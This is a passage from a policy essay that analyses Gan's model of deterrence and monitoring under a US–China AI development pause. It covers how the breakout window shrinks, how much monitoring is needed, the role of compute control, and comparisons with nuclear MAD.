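The window starts at 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because most of the follower's progress initially comes from learning what the leader has already done. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

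During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Even if neither trains a better model, a secret programme that starts later has more compute and can overtake the leader sooner:

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed a month | Within the maximum of 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
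| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter a breakout exceeds the benefit of cooperation. Gan applies this to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. With these inputs, cooperation would stop being worthwhile less than a third of the way through the pause.

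Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the other national values are also illustrative, so the date is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, close to the end of the example's 36-month pause, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the first day. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves to month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the assumed cost.

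The model also treats the follower's overtaking the leader as decisive, which it may not be. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field. If only that final goal mattered, this breakout would fail even without monitoring. But a secret advance by the leader could become decisive sooner than Gan's main example assumes, which would shorten the agreement.

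At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's model, cheating merely stops being profitable on average, and a country that attempts a breakout anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. To lower that to 10% with a 12-month window, the countries would need ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. Under MAD, a nuclear attacker faces near-certain ruin, whereas a country that cheats in Gan's model takes a gamble that a cautious government would refuse but a reckless one might accept.

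A very dangerous race can weaken the threat further. Gan raises the risk of catastrophe from racing from 40% to 80%, a figure taken from another part of the model. The leader would then rather fall behind than restart, so the follower has no punishment to fear. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous and restores the threat after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Leaders who are sufficiently afraid of AI would find it hard to deter a rival by threatening to build it.

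Control of compute can lengthen the window. Gan represents restrictions on hardware by cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the flow of ideas from the leader, as better security might, raises it to 14.9. The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, somewhat faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. In this model, a pause that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking. Secret progress in algorithms could still shorten it.

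### Deterring a weapon's use and preventing its creation

MAD lets both sides keep their weapons and is meant to prevent either from using them. Compute control is meant to stop a dangerous capability from arising, or from reaching people who don't yet have it. MAIM and Gan's agreement use deterrence for this kind of prevention, so they depend on detecting a project while it is still under way. A government can count on noticing a nuclear explosion, but it may never learn that a rival has finished training a secret model.

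This also makes prevention more vulnerable to technical progress. Each improvement in training methods lets a secret project use fewer chips, which makes the project harder to find and leaves a saboteur with less to destroy. MAD between two nuclear powers doesn't weaken when bombs become cheaper to build, because both already have enough to destroy each other.

Deterrence can still restrain a hostile state after it has acquired a dangerous AI capability, which compute control can't do. A government that has copied a frontier model may run it on its own chips, but it still has cities and an army to lose, and its leaders want to stay in power. It therefore has good reason not to release a virus that others could trace back to it.

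The threat of retaliation does not deter a group that nobody can identify, or one whose members want to die. MAD has never been tested against such a group, because only states have had nuclear weapons. Governments have instead tried to deter potential suppliers. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold the country fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. Investigators might be able to trace nuclear material from its composition, but a virus or malware may carry no sign of which AI model helped to design it, and the developer of an open-weight model has supplied the same file to everyone.
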